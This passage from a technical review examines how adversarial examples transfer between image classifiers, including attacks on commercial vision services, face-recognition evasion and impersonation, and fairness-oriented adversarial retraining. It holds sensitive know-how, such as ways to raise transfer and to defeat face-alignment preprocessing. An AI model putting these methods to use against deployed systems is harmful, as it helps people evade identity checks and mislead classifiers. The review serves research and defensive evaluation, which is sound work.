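AutoAttack's transfer depended most on whether the networks shared the exact design, while CW-EOT's depended more on pretraining and training data. The researchers suggest that networks of the same design respond similarly to small local changes, while networks trained on the same data learn the same cues even if their designs differ. CW-EOT may have relied less on shared design because its changes had to survive rotations and shifts, so they couldn't depend on exact pixel positions. But CW-EOT also had to push the surrogate past its decision threshold by a set margin, so the study doesn't show which difference between the attacks was responsible.

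Attackers could exploit the effect of pretraining because many developers start from the same public networks. An attacker could start from one of them too, even if the developer's training data are secret. But overlapping training data did not guarantee transfer. Under CW-EOT, transfer between detectors trained on all manipulations and those trained only on edited faces was 13% to 14%, compared with 24% to 34% for the other three kinds of manipulation.

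A target can also be vulnerable even when the average transfer rate is low. For each image, the researchers checked whether an adversarial example from any surrogate would fool the target. They excluded surrogates that had the same design as the target or had been trained on all of the target's manipulated images. On average, at least one example still fooled the target for 64.5% of images. This is an upper bound on the danger, since an attacker who gets no feedback from the target wouldn't know which example to submit.

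Other experiments show that transfer declines as model designs diverge. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (*LGV*, 2022) altered 2,000 photographs to fool a ResNet-50. The altered images succeeded 45.3% of the time against a separately trained ResNet-50, 29.6% against the deeper ResNet-152 and only 5.3% against Inception-v3, which has a different convolutional design.

Adversarial examples can transfer better to a fragile model of a different type than to models like the one attacked. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) attacked a convolutional network that classified handwritten digits. On average, their examples fooled 8% of 100 other networks with the same design and training data, but 74% of 100 random forests.

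### The size of the change

In the linear approximation, the target's loss rises in proportion to the budget, so a larger budget can make up for poor alignment. Zhang and colleagues tested this with normally trained surrogates. On CIFAR-10, their attacks' success rate against a ResNet-50 rose from 54.3% with a budget of 4/255 to 79.9% with 8/255 and 92.8% with 16/255. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the success rate against a VGG-16 rose from 11.2% to 28.7% and 61.7% with the same budgets.

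Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that the perturbation budget used in many transfer studies, 16/255, is too large. A large enough change damages the image itself, so several models may fail on it without sharing a weakness. They created adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 with seven attacks and tested them on three networks of other designs, using 500 images that every model had classified correctly. The strongest attack, OPS, transforms the input while it searches. Its average transfer rate was 71.9% at 16/255 but only 14.3% at 4/255.

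The drop shows that results at one budget are a poor guide to results at another, but it doesn't show that damage to the image caused the higher figure. Ordinary projected gradient descent had the same budget of 16/255 and fooled the targets only 6.2% of the time, so the budget alone cannot explain the success of OPS. Random noise of the same size, which Szegedy and colleagues used in an early experiment, would be a better control.

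### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

Targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong answer, transfer less often than untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with a budget of 8/255, Zhang and colleagues fooled the ResNet-50 79.9% of the time with untargeted attacks and 39.4% with targeted ones. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, six of the seven attacks had targeted transfer rates below 2% even with a budget of 16/255, and the seventh, OPS, reached 11.7%.

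The gradient account suggests why untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones. An untargeted attack only has to lower the score of the correct class relative to some other class, so it can transfer even if the surrogate and the target give different wrong answers. A targeted attack needs the same direction to lead to the chosen class in both models, which is a much stricter requirement when there are hundreds of classes.

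With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent because each input has only one wrong label. For example, if a lender's model should approve an applicant, its only possible error is to reject them. The very low targeted transfer rates on ImageNet are therefore a poor guide to attacks on models that approve or reject people.

### Going past the boundary

An attack can stop as soon as it crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, or continue until the surrogate assigns high confidence to the wrong answer. Since the target's boundary may be slightly farther away, an attack that continues should transfer better.

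*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) provides indirect evidence by comparing loss functions for targeted attacks. Let z be the surrogate's score for the chosen class and p the probability it assigns to that class. The usual cross-entropy loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to z is −(1 − p). As p approaches 1, the slope approaches zero, so raising z further barely reduces the loss. The logit loss is −z, whose slope is always −1, so raising z continues to reduce the loss at the same rate.

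With a normally trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255, switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss raised the success rate of targeted attacks on Xception, another convolutional network, from 10.4% to 45.9%. On a vision transformer, the rate rose only from 0.8% to 3.9%. Confidence may not fully explain the gains, because cross-entropy also lowers the scores of competing classes, so the two losses can push the image in different directions. The logit loss's advantage also disappeared for most convolutional targets when the surrogate had stronger adversarial training.

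At the other extreme, Katzir and Elovici used an attack that moves along the surrogate's boundary and produces examples very close to it. This may be one reason so few of their examples transferred between almost identical networks.

### Different random seeds

Training usually starts from random weights, which the random seed determines. To isolate the seed's effect, Katzir and Elovici trained 101 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same design and data but different starting weights. They used one as the surrogate and generated 100 adversarial examples from each of 100 images. On average, an example fooled 36% of the other networks, and 23% gave the same wrong answer as the surrogate.

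How often an adversarial example transferred depended more on the original image than on the change made to it. In the digit experiment, the standard deviation of an example's transfer rate was 0.18 across all examples but 0.02 among those made from the same image. Most images were hard to attack, but some were easy to attack on many networks.

They then trained a second surrogate from another seed and repeated the CIFAR-10 attack with identical settings. In 80% of comparisons, matching examples from the two surrogates had the same outcome on the target, but many of these were shared failures. When they excluded examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%. They conclude that an attacker cannot reliably predict whether a particular example will work, even with full knowledge of the target's design and training data. This matters to someone trying to pass an airport's face-recognition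 system, who might not accept a 20% chance of being caught.

Average transfer rates are easier to reproduce than results for individual inputs. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 attacks with surrogates from three seeds, the error bars for normally trained surrogates were at most about 3.5 percentage points for untargeted attacks. A transfer rate can thus be a reasonable estimate for a large batch of inputs even if it is little help in predicting the result for any one of them. But averages can also be unstable for some surrogates. Attacks from a surrogate trained with a penalty on its input gradients fooled the VGG-16 on ImageNette 62.5% of the time, with an error bar of 14.3 points. The deepfake study trained each detector only once, so its averages over many pairs are more reliable than its results for any single pair.

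### Are robust networks better surrogates?

Adversarial training makes a network harder to attack, but researchers have reached different conclusions about whether it also makes the network a better surrogate. The answer depends on whether the target has had similar training or is a "standard" network, meaning one trained without such a defence.

Springer and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer better to standard targets when the surrogate is slightly robust. They used ResNet-50 surrogates adversarially trained with perturbation budgets from 0 to 5, measured as Euclidean length. With the logit loss, the success rate of targeted attacks on Xception rose from 45.9% for the standard surrogate to 77.2% for a training budget of 0.1, then fell to 56.1% for a budget of 1. The rates on a vision transformer for the same three surrogates were 3.9%, 33.4% and 36.0%, so the best amount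 of robustness depended on the target.

They suggest that a slightly robust network relies on patterns that many networks use, whereas a very robust one doesn't use the fragile patterns that standard networks still depend on. They tested this by altering each image so that the surrogate's internal representation of it resembled that of a different image, then measuring whether the target's did too. With Xception as the target, the cosine similarity rose from 0.46 with a standard surrogate to 0.59 at a training budget of 0.1, then fell to 0.40 at a budget of 5.

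Zhang and colleagues found the same rise and fall, and in their experiments the benefit of adversarially training the surrogate also depended on the attack budget. Against the VGG-16 on ImageNette, it raised the success rate of untargeted attacks from 11.2% to 14.7% at a budget of 4/255, and from 61.7% to 96.5% at 16/255. Against one CIFAR-10 target, it lowered the success rate from 70.7% to 65.3% at the smallest budget.

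Two later studies seem to contradict each other. One of them, *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, December 2025), reported that adversarial examples transfer better to both standard and robust targets when they are made on robust surrogate networks rather than standard ones. The robust networks were trained with a perturbation budget of 2/255, and the attacks altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255. Standard targets classified 32.9% of the altered images correctly when the surrogates were standard and 26.6% when they were robust. Robust targets classified 48.1% correctly with standard surrogates and 13.2% with robust ones.

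Robust networks make more mistakes than standard ones even on unaltered images, so these accuracies should be compared with accuracy on clean photographs, which averaged 64.3% for the robust targets and 78.3% for the standard ones. Attacks from robust surrogates lowered accuracy by about 51 or 52 percentage points in both groups. The choice of surrogate mattered mainly for robust targets, which lost only 16 points to attacks from standard surrogates. Within design families, standard surrogates sometimes worked better than robust ones. For example, a standard DenseNet-121 was a better surrogate than its robust version against a standard DenseNet-201.

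Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) found the opposite for standard targets in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, first released in November 2025. They ran nine attacks on 181 models, many of them from a public leaderboard of defended networks. On CIFAR-10, attacks from standard surrogates raised the error of standard targets by an average of 71.4 percentage points, compared with 14.7 to 22.2 points for attacks from defended surrogates. Against defended targets, defended surrogates worked better, raising error by 7.2 to 9.0 points compared with 2.5 for standard surrogates. The ImageNet results had the same pattern.

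| Study | Attack | Better surrogate against standard targets | Better surrogate against robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | Targeted, mainly 16/255 | Slightly robust | More robust |
| Zhang and colleagues | Both goals, 4/255 to 16/255 | Slightly robust, especially at larger budgets | Main tests used standard targets |
| Awad and colleagues | Untargeted, 16/255 | Robust on average | Robust |
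| Fenaux and colleagues | Untargeted, 4/255 and 8/255 | Standard | Robust |

Different attack budgets probably explain part of the disagreement about standard targets. On ImageNet, Awad and colleagues allowed changes four times as large as Fenaux and colleagues did. With a small budget, an attacker may fail to fool even the robust surrogate. Wang and colleagues attacked four robust ImageNet classifiers directly with a budget of 4/255 and succeeded on only 14% to 42% of images.

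The budget cannot explain the difference on CIFAR-10, because Zhang and colleagues also used 8/255 and found that adversarial training improved their surrogate. The strength of the training is a likelier cause. The leaderboard tests CIFAR-10 networks against changes of 8/255, so its entries are probably much more robust than the surrogates that work best for attacking standard targets. This explanation is supported by results from an attack that trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate before using it, which may undo some of the defence. In the experiments by Fenaux and colleagues, this attack raised the error of standard targets by more than 85 points, even when it used the median or best defended surrogate.

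Some of the conflict remains. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a training budget of 2/255 per value allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 2/255 × √150,528, or about 3.0. That is far above the 0.1 that Springer and colleagues found best for convolutional targets, yet the surrogates that Awad and colleagues trained this way still beat standard ones. Untargeted attacks may work with a wider range of surrogates, but the two kinds of adversarial training also differ in more than perturbation length.

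Whether more robustness helps an already defended surrogate against robust targets is also unsettled. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by robustness, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking and used these ten as surrogates against the other defended networks. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that robustness doesn't matter much once a surrogate is defended. But with only ten surrogates, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

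### Shared weaknesses among defended models

The studies agree that attacks on a robust target work better from a robust surrogate. Wang and colleagues argue that defences with similar aims leave models with similar weaknesses, so an attacker who breaks a public defence may also break private ones. However, the average transfer rate among the four robust classifiers was only 5.8% with a budget of 4/255, though direct attacks on these targets also failed most of the time.

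To account for this, they divided the transfer rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target. In one test, three systems that answer questions about images differed only in which robust network they used to process the image. Attacks built on one system fooled another 11.6% of the time, while a white-box attack on the second succeeded 12.8% of the time. Attacks made without access to the target were therefore only slightly less successful, although the target resisted most attacks of either kind. When the attacks were built on a system with a standard image network instead, they fooled the robust systems at most 0.6% of the time.

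Transfer was much stronger among purifiers, which try to remove adversarial changes from an image before it is classified. Wang and colleagues built attacks through a purifier based on a diffusion model, which removes noise from images step by step. With a budget of 4/255, these attacks fooled systems with eight other purifiers 58% to 96% of the time. Every system used the same classifier, and the attacker had full access to it, so this was an easier test than attacking an unknown system. Even with a shared classifier, attacks built through a simple averaging filter fooled one of the diffusion-based systems only 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for those built through the diffusion purifier.

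Adversarial training and fairness constraints both add a requirement to ordinary training, and either can change a model's gradients. An attacker might therefore do better against a fairness-constrained target by using a surrogate trained under the same constraint. This is a reasonable hypothesis given the results for robust models, but those results don't test it. They may not apply to fairness constraints, because adversarial training directly penalises sensitivity to small changes in the input and a fairness constraint need not.

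### Ways to raise transfer

Attackers can also improve transfer by making the surrogate's gradient less specific to one model. An ensemble combines the gradients of several surrogates. Suppose each gradient consists of a part shared with the target and a private part of equal length, with all these parts at right angles. One surrogate's gradient then has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared direction. Averaging ten surrogates leaves the shared part unchanged but shrinks the private part to 1/√10 of its length, which raises the cosine to 0.95. Input transformations, such as randomly resizing the image at each step, favour changes that don't depend on exact pixel positions. Momentum, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, makes the search less likely to follow irregularities specific to the surrogate. Smoother surrogates help because their gradients stay accurate over larger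 changes to the input.

Gubri and colleagues compared several of these methods using a ResNet-50 surrogate and a DenseNet-201 target. The basic attack succeeded 17.5% of the time, momentum raised this to 22.0%, and input transformations raised it to 41.6%. Their own method, LGV, continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate, saves its weights at regular intervals and uses a different saved version at each step of the attack. LGV succeeded 69.3% of the time alone and 82.3% when combined with the other two methods. They found that the saved versions lay in flatter regions of the loss and that attacking a model with their averaged weights led to flatter peaks. If the target's loss is a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's, a point on a flat peak is more likely than one on a narrow peak to have a high loss on both models.

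Making a surrogate more accurate or varied does not always improve transfer. Zhang and colleagues combined two training methods that encourage smoothness and raised attack success against the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 from 54.3% to 83.1%, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. But when they trained the surrogate on blends of pairs of images, a common way to improve accuracy, success fell to 34.7%, and to 18.5% with stronger blending. They attribute the fall to the changed training data, which left the surrogate's gradients less aligned with those of targets trained on ordinary images.

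## How well do transferred attacks work on deployed systems?

In most laboratory tests, the surrogate and the target use the same classes and receive the image in the same form. A commercial service has its own list of labels, an unknown design and unknown training data, and it may crop, resize or compress an image before classifying it. Each of these differences can make a transferred attack fail, and together they make success harder to define.

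### Four commercial services in 2022

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu et al., 2022) reports the first large-scale test of transferred attacks on commercial services. The researchers attacked the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba, which have probably replaced their models since. They trained surrogates on about 5,000 photographs in ten classes. Most of the surrogates were ResNets with 18, 34 or 50 layers, with or without ImageNet pretraining, and a few were Inception or VGG networks. The researchers combined these surrogates with nine attacks to get 180 settings, then altered the same 200 photographs in each setting, producing 36,000 adversarial examples. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1 of the brightness range, or about 25/255.

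The services return several labels with confidence scores, so Mao and colleagues listed the acceptable labels for each class and ignored labels with low confidence. They counted an attack as successful if no acceptable label remained. Across the ResNet settings, the average success rate was 23.2% on Google, 19.3% on Baidu, 7.1% on AWS and 6.4% on Alibaba. These figures include any photographs that a service misclassified before the attack. The researchers warn against using them to rank the services, because they tested only a few classes and matched the services' labels to those classes by hand.

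The experiment was repeated on services that classify faces as male or female. Under attack, Baidu misclassified 11.7% of men and 6.9% of women, while Alibaba misclassified 4.9% of men and 8.2% of women. An attack meant only to cause errors may therefore affect two groups differently, and the group it affects more may depend on the service. However, some of the difference between men and women could have existed before the attack.

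Several laboratory findings did not carry over:

- **Simple surrogates.** Demontis and colleagues had found that simpler surrogates were better on average. On the commercial services, VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGG networks by about 8 percentage points, and the depth of a ResNet made no clear difference to object recognition. The two studies measured complexity differently, though, since Demontis and colleagues mostly varied regularisation.
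- **The best design.** An earlier study had found that VGG surrogates transferred well to all targets and others rarely transferred beyond their own family. No design dominated on the commercial services.
- **Confidence.** A larger gap between the surrogate's raw scores for the wrong class and the runner-up did not reliably improve transfer. The gap between their probabilities was a better guide.
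- **Targeted attacks.** Earlier work had found that these almost never transfer. Here, the surrogate's wrong label appeared in 3% to 10% of responses, but this was a lenient test because the correct label could appear as well.

A single large step still worked better than many small ones on deployed systems. Pretraining the surrogate lowered the success rate by about 2 points on objects and raised it slightly on faces, but in the later deepfake-detector study, shared pretraining clearly helped.

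### Averages and random noise

The average over all settings is what an attacker would expect from picking a surrogate and an attack at random. The table compares this average with an estimate for one good combination, the fast gradient sign method on VGG-16. The estimate is the sum of the coefficients in the study's regression. The last column shows the success of random noise.

| Service | Average over ResNet settings | Gradient sign on VGG-16 (estimate) | Selected random noise |
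|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 45% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 42% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 29% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 30% | 25.4% |

To make the noise, Mao and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every value in the image by 0.1, trying up to 1,000 times until the result fooled the surrogate. The noise used no gradients, yet it beat the average attack on every service and came within about 6 points of the good combination on three of them. Much of the attacks' success may therefore come from the size of the change rather than from weaknesses the models share. The researchers selected the noise for fooling the surrogate, so it isn't a pure control. Unselected noise would show the effect of size alone more clearly.

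The choice of images can also inflate the measured success of an attack. Adversarial examples transferred better when the surrogate had already misclassified the original photograph. Mao and colleagues suggest that such photographs lie close to the decision boundary. But a service is also more likely to misclassify these photographs without any attack, and those errors would count as successful attacks under the study's measure.

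Averaging over surrogates can also hide risk. In the deepfake-detector study, average transfer was low, but for most images at least one surrogate produced an attack that transferred.

### Face recognition

A face-recognition system finds the face in a photograph, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and crops it. A network turns the cropped image into a list of numbers. The system compares this list with a stored one and declares a match if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. An attacker may want to avoid a match (dodging) or to be matched with someone else (impersonation).

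Preprocessing can defeat an attack even if the attacker has an exact copy of the network. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) crafted and tested dodging attacks on the same network, using 3,000 photographs. When only the face detection software differed, success fell from 100% to 22% for the worst pairing. The resizing method mattered little.

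Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined 13 published methods for protecting people's photographs from face recognition and found only one that aligned the face when testing its protection. The others resized the whole photograph or cropped it roughly, which deployed systems don't do. Putting the same altered photographs through a realistic sequence of steps cut the success of a standard momentum attack from 54.8% to 24.3%. The success of another attack, which spread its perturbation unevenly over the image, fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. On three newer networks not used as surrogates, the momentum attack lost 90% to 98% of its success.

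The size of such a drop depends on how often the attack worked to begin with. In another test, realistic preparation reduced the momentum attack's success by 2.7 points with a budget of 8/255, 22.2 points with 16/255 and 5.2 points with 32/255. At the smallest budget the attack rarely worked anyway, and at the largest it usually had success to spare. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also measured

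Δcos = cos(whole image) − cos(aligned face)

where each cosine compares the altered photograph with the original after the same preparation. A negative value means that the altered photograph still looks more like its owner to the realistic system than to the test system. The average shift stayed between −0.028 and −0.037 at every budget. This measure needs no match threshold, but it can't say how many people a system would recognise.

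Setting thresholds too low caused a separate error. Ten of the 13 methods used the same four thresholds, which should have produced false matches about 1% of the time but produced them 2.3% to 5.4% of the time on whole photographs. A low threshold makes dodging look harder than it is and impersonation look easier.

An attacker can correct much of the mismatch by including the alignment step when computing the gradient, which raised attack success by 24 to 58 points on the newer networks and a commercial system. A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that the attacker prepared the image wrongly, so developers can't rely on it as a defence.

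Transfer also depends on the attack method. *StyleAT* (2026) tested two attacks on seven face-recognition networks. On the study's transferability measure, one attack scored 0.76 and 0.86 for two datasets, while the other, DiffPrivate, scored 0.43 and 0.68. Running DiffPrivate for fewer steps did not help, so the difference does not seem to come from overfitting to the surrogate through too many steps.

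### Transfer with and without queries

Results on a current commercial service can vary greatly with the test data. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) attacked an AWS face-comparison service. They generated a new face of the opposite sex that the service would still match to the original person, rather than making small changes to a photograph. On LFW, a standard set of photographs, this worked without queries in 48% of attempts to generate a male face and 24% of attempts to generate a female one. On FairFace, a more demographically balanced set, it almost never worked.

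Kim and colleagues then let the attacker compare the person's photograph with 100 reference faces and use the returned scores. The attacker also had to compare the reference faces with one another, but only once. Success rose to 86–91% on LFW and 91–94% on FairFace. Altered versions of the researchers' own faces, made using the AWS scores, also passed identity checks on several dating apps. At least two of the apps use Amazon's face-recognition technology, so an attack developed through one company's access to a shared supplier can affect another company's users.

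Tests of attacks on physical systems have been smaller. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch that transferred between two well-known face-recognition networks, but the physical test involved only ten people indoors and no commercial system.

An adversarial image may stop working once someone uploads it elsewhere, even if the attack could query its target. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) applied ordinary JPEG compression to images from four query-based attacks. Only 1% to 19% of the images lost less than 0.05 of the target's confidence in the wrong class. For the best attack, however, 89% lost less than 0.3, so an image could fail the stricter test and still be harmful. The study did not test transferred examples, but they would have to survive the same compression.

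### Comparing attacks on equal terms

Researchers often introduce an attack by showing that it transfers better than earlier ones, but the comparison means little if they leave out the strongest earlier attacks or give their own a larger budget. Tests on commercial services can also be very small. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports an attack that did at least 5% better than the others it tested on Baidu's service, but the test used 60 images, so a difference of 5 percentage points would be three images.

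In February 2026, Wang and colleagues released a benchmark of more than 100 transfer attacks. Most attacks used the same ResNet-50 surrogate, 1,000 images and perturbation budget of 16/255. Iterative untargeted attacks normally ran for ten steps. The researchers tested the resulting images on the surrogate and 12 other models, including vision transformers and five defended systems.

Several newer attacks did worse than older ones. The momentum attack had an average success rate of 33.1% on the 12 other models, and variance tuning, which also uses gradients from nearby points, averaged 48.8%. Two later methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged only 31.0% and 34.9%. Attacks that transform the image or the surrogate during the search often did better than those that only change how the gradient is used, and one of them, OPS, had the highest average, 90.4%. The researchers criticise earlier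 papers for comparing image-transformation attacks with weaker gradient attacks instead of with one another.

The averages above leave out the surrogate, but the benchmark's own averages include it, which makes attacks that overfit to it look better. With the surrogate included, a single gradient-sign step averages 30.3% and ten smaller steps average 27.7%. Without it, they average 28.7% and 21.7%, so the gap widens from 2.6 points to 7.0.

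The correction matters more for attacks built on several surrogates. The benchmark's basic ensemble attack combined four networks, and its published average of 66.8% included all four as targets. On the nine models outside the ensemble, it averaged 52.2%, compared with 27.7% for the momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone. Combining surrogates still helped a lot, but less than the published average might suggest.

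Counting images that the target already got wrong also inflates attack success rates. One adversarially trained target misclassified about 40% of images under each of the three weakest gradient attacks, although these attacks had very different effects on standard models, so it probably misclassified nearly that many without an attack. OPS raised its error to 60.9%, but may account for only about 21 percentage points of that.

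Among methods that transform the image, the most successful for targeted attacks was developed for untargeted ones. Its success rate averaged 56.6% across all 13 models, including the surrogate, compared with 41.3% for the best method designed specifically for targeted attacks. Both almost always failed on the defended systems that remove or resist small changes, except for one older denoising defence.

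The benchmark is fairer than most earlier comparisons, but some attacks still use much more computation in the same ten steps because they compute many gradients at each step. The use of a single perturbation budget also matters, because OPS transferred far less often in another study when its budget fell to 4/255.

### Choosing surrogates by similarity

A developer who wants to test a model before release cannot try every surrogate an attacker might use. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes choosing some surrogates that resemble the target internally and some that don't. The similar ones should share many of the target's weaknesses, while the dissimilar ones might reveal others.

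They measure resemblance by centred kernel alignment (CKA). The developer gives both networks the same inputs and records their internal activations. For each network, a matrix then shows how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. If K and L are the two matrices,

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how closely the patterns in two matrices correspond. The result lies between 0 and 1. Cox and Bunzel suggest using at least one surrogate with a similarity of 0.55 or more and at least one with 0.35 or less, with at least three surrogates in total and preferably five. The developer would attack each surrogate, try the examples on the target and use regression to estimate the risk.

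The attacks are ordinary transfer attacks that don't query the target, but choosing the surrogates requires the target's activations. Only someone with inside access, such as a developer or an auditor, could therefore use the method. Cox and Bunzel cite earlier work in which CKA helped predict attack success, but report no experiments of their own. Their thresholds come from the range of similarities among convolutional networks, so other kinds of model would need new ones.

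Internal similarity also predicts shared weaknesses only imperfectly, because networks with different activations can compute the same function, and random forests have no comparable activations. A cautious developer would report the result for each surrogate as well as the overall estimate, since one unexpected success may matter more than a low average.

### Proving that an attack will succeed

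*Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) guarantees that its method will find an adversarial example for a black-box model. The method works on one image at a time.

1. The attacker asks the target to label about 300 images, including the one to be attacked, and trains a surrogate on the answers.
2. The attacker finds a change of at most δ per pixel that fools the surrogate, and submits the altered image to the target.
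3. If the target isn't fooled, the attacker adds the failed example and the target's answer to the training data, retrains the surrogate, and searches a smaller region around that example.

Each new example must be closer to the previous one by a factor t, which is less than 1. After j rounds, the distance between successive examples is therefore at most tʲ⁻¹δ. The proof assumes that the surrogate's scores change by at most γ times the distance between two inputs. It also assumes that the surrogate agrees with the target on every stored example, and that half the gap between its two highest scores there exceeds a fixed margin ε. Once

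tʲ⁻¹δ < ε/γ

the last two examples are so close that the surrogate must put them in the same class. The newest one fools the surrogate, so the surrogate must also put the previous one in a wrong class. But the surrogate agrees with the target on the previous example, so the target must already have got it wrong. The search would therefore have succeeded by then.

The argument also assumes that the attacker can fool the surrogate in every round. If the target classifies every image within δ correctly, this assumption must eventually fail, because a surrogate that meets the other conditions cannot be fooled in a small enough region. The theorem therefore can't show in advance that a particular model is vulnerable.

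The guarantee may also begin to apply too late. Chistyakova and Pautov used t = 0.99 and δ = 0.125. With those values, if γ were 10 and ε were 0.1, the inequality would hold only after about 250 rounds. They allowed 500 queries on ImageNet, and the initial labels used about 300 of them, leaving about 200.

The method found an adversarial example for all 100 images in every test, with an average of 291 to 490 queries per image. Some rival methods that have no guarantee also succeeded every time, though usually with a larger maximum change to a pixel. On ImageNet, the method's average maximum change was 0.12 to 0.17, two to three times the 16/255 used in the benchmark. In three of the four ImageNet tests it also exceeded δ, so the experiments do not seem to have stayed within the theorem's limit.

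The attacker needs no access to the target's parameters, and one version of the method uses only the labels the target outputs. But the attacker must still query the target. Like the early attack on MetaMind's digit classifier, the method uses the target's outputs to build the surrogate, and it also uses each failed attempt to improve the next.

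## What would it mean for transfer to hold for fairness constraints?

Most of the attacks described so far aimed only to cause errors, no matter whom the errors affected. Delobelle and colleagues instead used attacks to make a classifier treat two groups more equally. They crafted the attacks on an ordinary surrogate and assumed they would be useful for a network trained to hide the protected attribute. As future work, they proposed attacking that network itself to see whether "transferability properties hold for fairness constraints". That phrase could mean at least three things, and an attack may transfer in one sense but not in another.

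### Attacks as training data

The method has two parts. The Reader, which is the gradient-reversal branch described earlier, is trained to predict the protected attribute. The Feeder produces extra training examples.

1. Train the network with the Reader attached.
2. Train a surrogate on the same data. The surrogate is a support vector machine that scores an input by its similarity to certain training examples, which allows its decision boundary to curve.
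3. Alter some training examples so that the surrogate misclassifies them, keeping each feature within a fixed distance of its original value.
4. Add the altered examples to the training data with their original labels, and start again.

Delobelle and colleagues hypothesised that the misclassified examples would expose unfair treatment of a group, and that retraining on them would correct it. But the attack in step 3 is designed to cause errors, and nothing in it refers to groups. *A Take on Obfuscation with Ethical Adversaries*, a short follow-up by Delobelle, Temple and colleagues, instead describes the Feeder as producing examples that make the protected attribute harder to predict. In that case, the test of transfer would be whether the examples fool the Reader, not whether they change the network's decision about the outcome.

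Attacking the network directly would have required major changes to the researchers' attack software, which did not support networks with several outputs.

### Results on three datasets

COMPAS covers 5,278 Black and white defendants, with race as the protected attribute. Adult covers about 32,000 people from census data and is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected attribute. German Credit covers only 1,000 loan applicants, divided into two groups at age 25.

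| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | No constraint | 71.5% | 0.466 | 0.449 |
| COMPAS | Reader only | 56.7% | 0.057 | 0.114 |
| COMPAS | Reader and Feeder | 79.4% | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Adult | No constraint | 83.9% | 0.173 | 0.096 |
| Adult | Reader only | 61.2% | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Adult | Reader and Feeder | 81.4% | 0.031 | 0.179 |
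| German Credit | No constraint | 70.5% | 0.018 | 0.198 |
| German Credit | Reader only | 71.0% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| German Credit | Reader and Feeder | 73.0% | 0.006 | 0.175 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives 2.192 as the equal opportunity gap of the unconstrained COMPAS network, but 2.192 is the ratio of the two groups' rates, and the gap between them cannot exceed 1.

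The full method had the smallest demographic parity gap on COMPAS. On Adult, it cut that gap from 0.173 to 0.031 but nearly doubled the equal opportunity gap, from 0.096 to 0.179. The reported demographic parity gap and ratio imply that the unconstrained network predicted a high income for about 25% of men and 7% of women, and the full method for about 14% of men and 11% of women. Most of the improvement came from giving fewer men the favourable prediction. Whether this network counts as fairer depends on the measure, and whether an attack on its fairness had transferred would also depend on the measure.

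The German Credit results provide little evidence. With the Reader alone, the network gave every applicant the same answer, which is perfectly equal but useless to a lender. The full method's accuracy gain of 2.5 percentage points could be due to chance, because the accuracy figures have margins of error of about 6 points.

The same arithmetic shows that the last column doesn't always measure equal opportunity as defined earlier. On COMPAS, the unconstrained network predicted 1 for about 86% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants, so 1 must mean predicted reoffending. On German Credit, it predicted 1 for about a quarter of each group, although 70% of applicants were good credit risks, so 1 probably means bad credit. On these two datasets, the column therefore compares people who reoffended or were bad risks. It compares people whose true label is favourable only on Adult. The demographic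 parity gap is the same whichever prediction is counted.

The figures for the best result, on COMPAS, are also inconsistent. The full method's gap of 0.026 and ratio of 0.840 imply that the network predicted reoffending for about 16% of one group and 14% of the other. But its F1 score, which averages performance on the two classes, was 0.793, and a score so close to the accuracy is possible only if the network predicted reoffending for at least a third of defendants. Unless the figures come from different runs, at least one of them is wrong.

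### Why fairer retraining is not evidence of transfer

Even if the improvement on COMPAS is real, it doesn't show that the attacks transferred, because Delobelle and colleagues never report how many of the surrogate's adversarial examples fooled the network.

Retraining could have helped even if none of them did. Each altered example keeps its original label, so adding it teaches the network to give similar people the same answer, which may smooth the decision boundary whether or not the network was wrong about that example before. In an extended version of the paper, Delobelle and colleagues suggest that the network probably benefits from more training examples. Accuracy on COMPAS was highest when the altered examples made up 25% of the training set, and fell when there were more.

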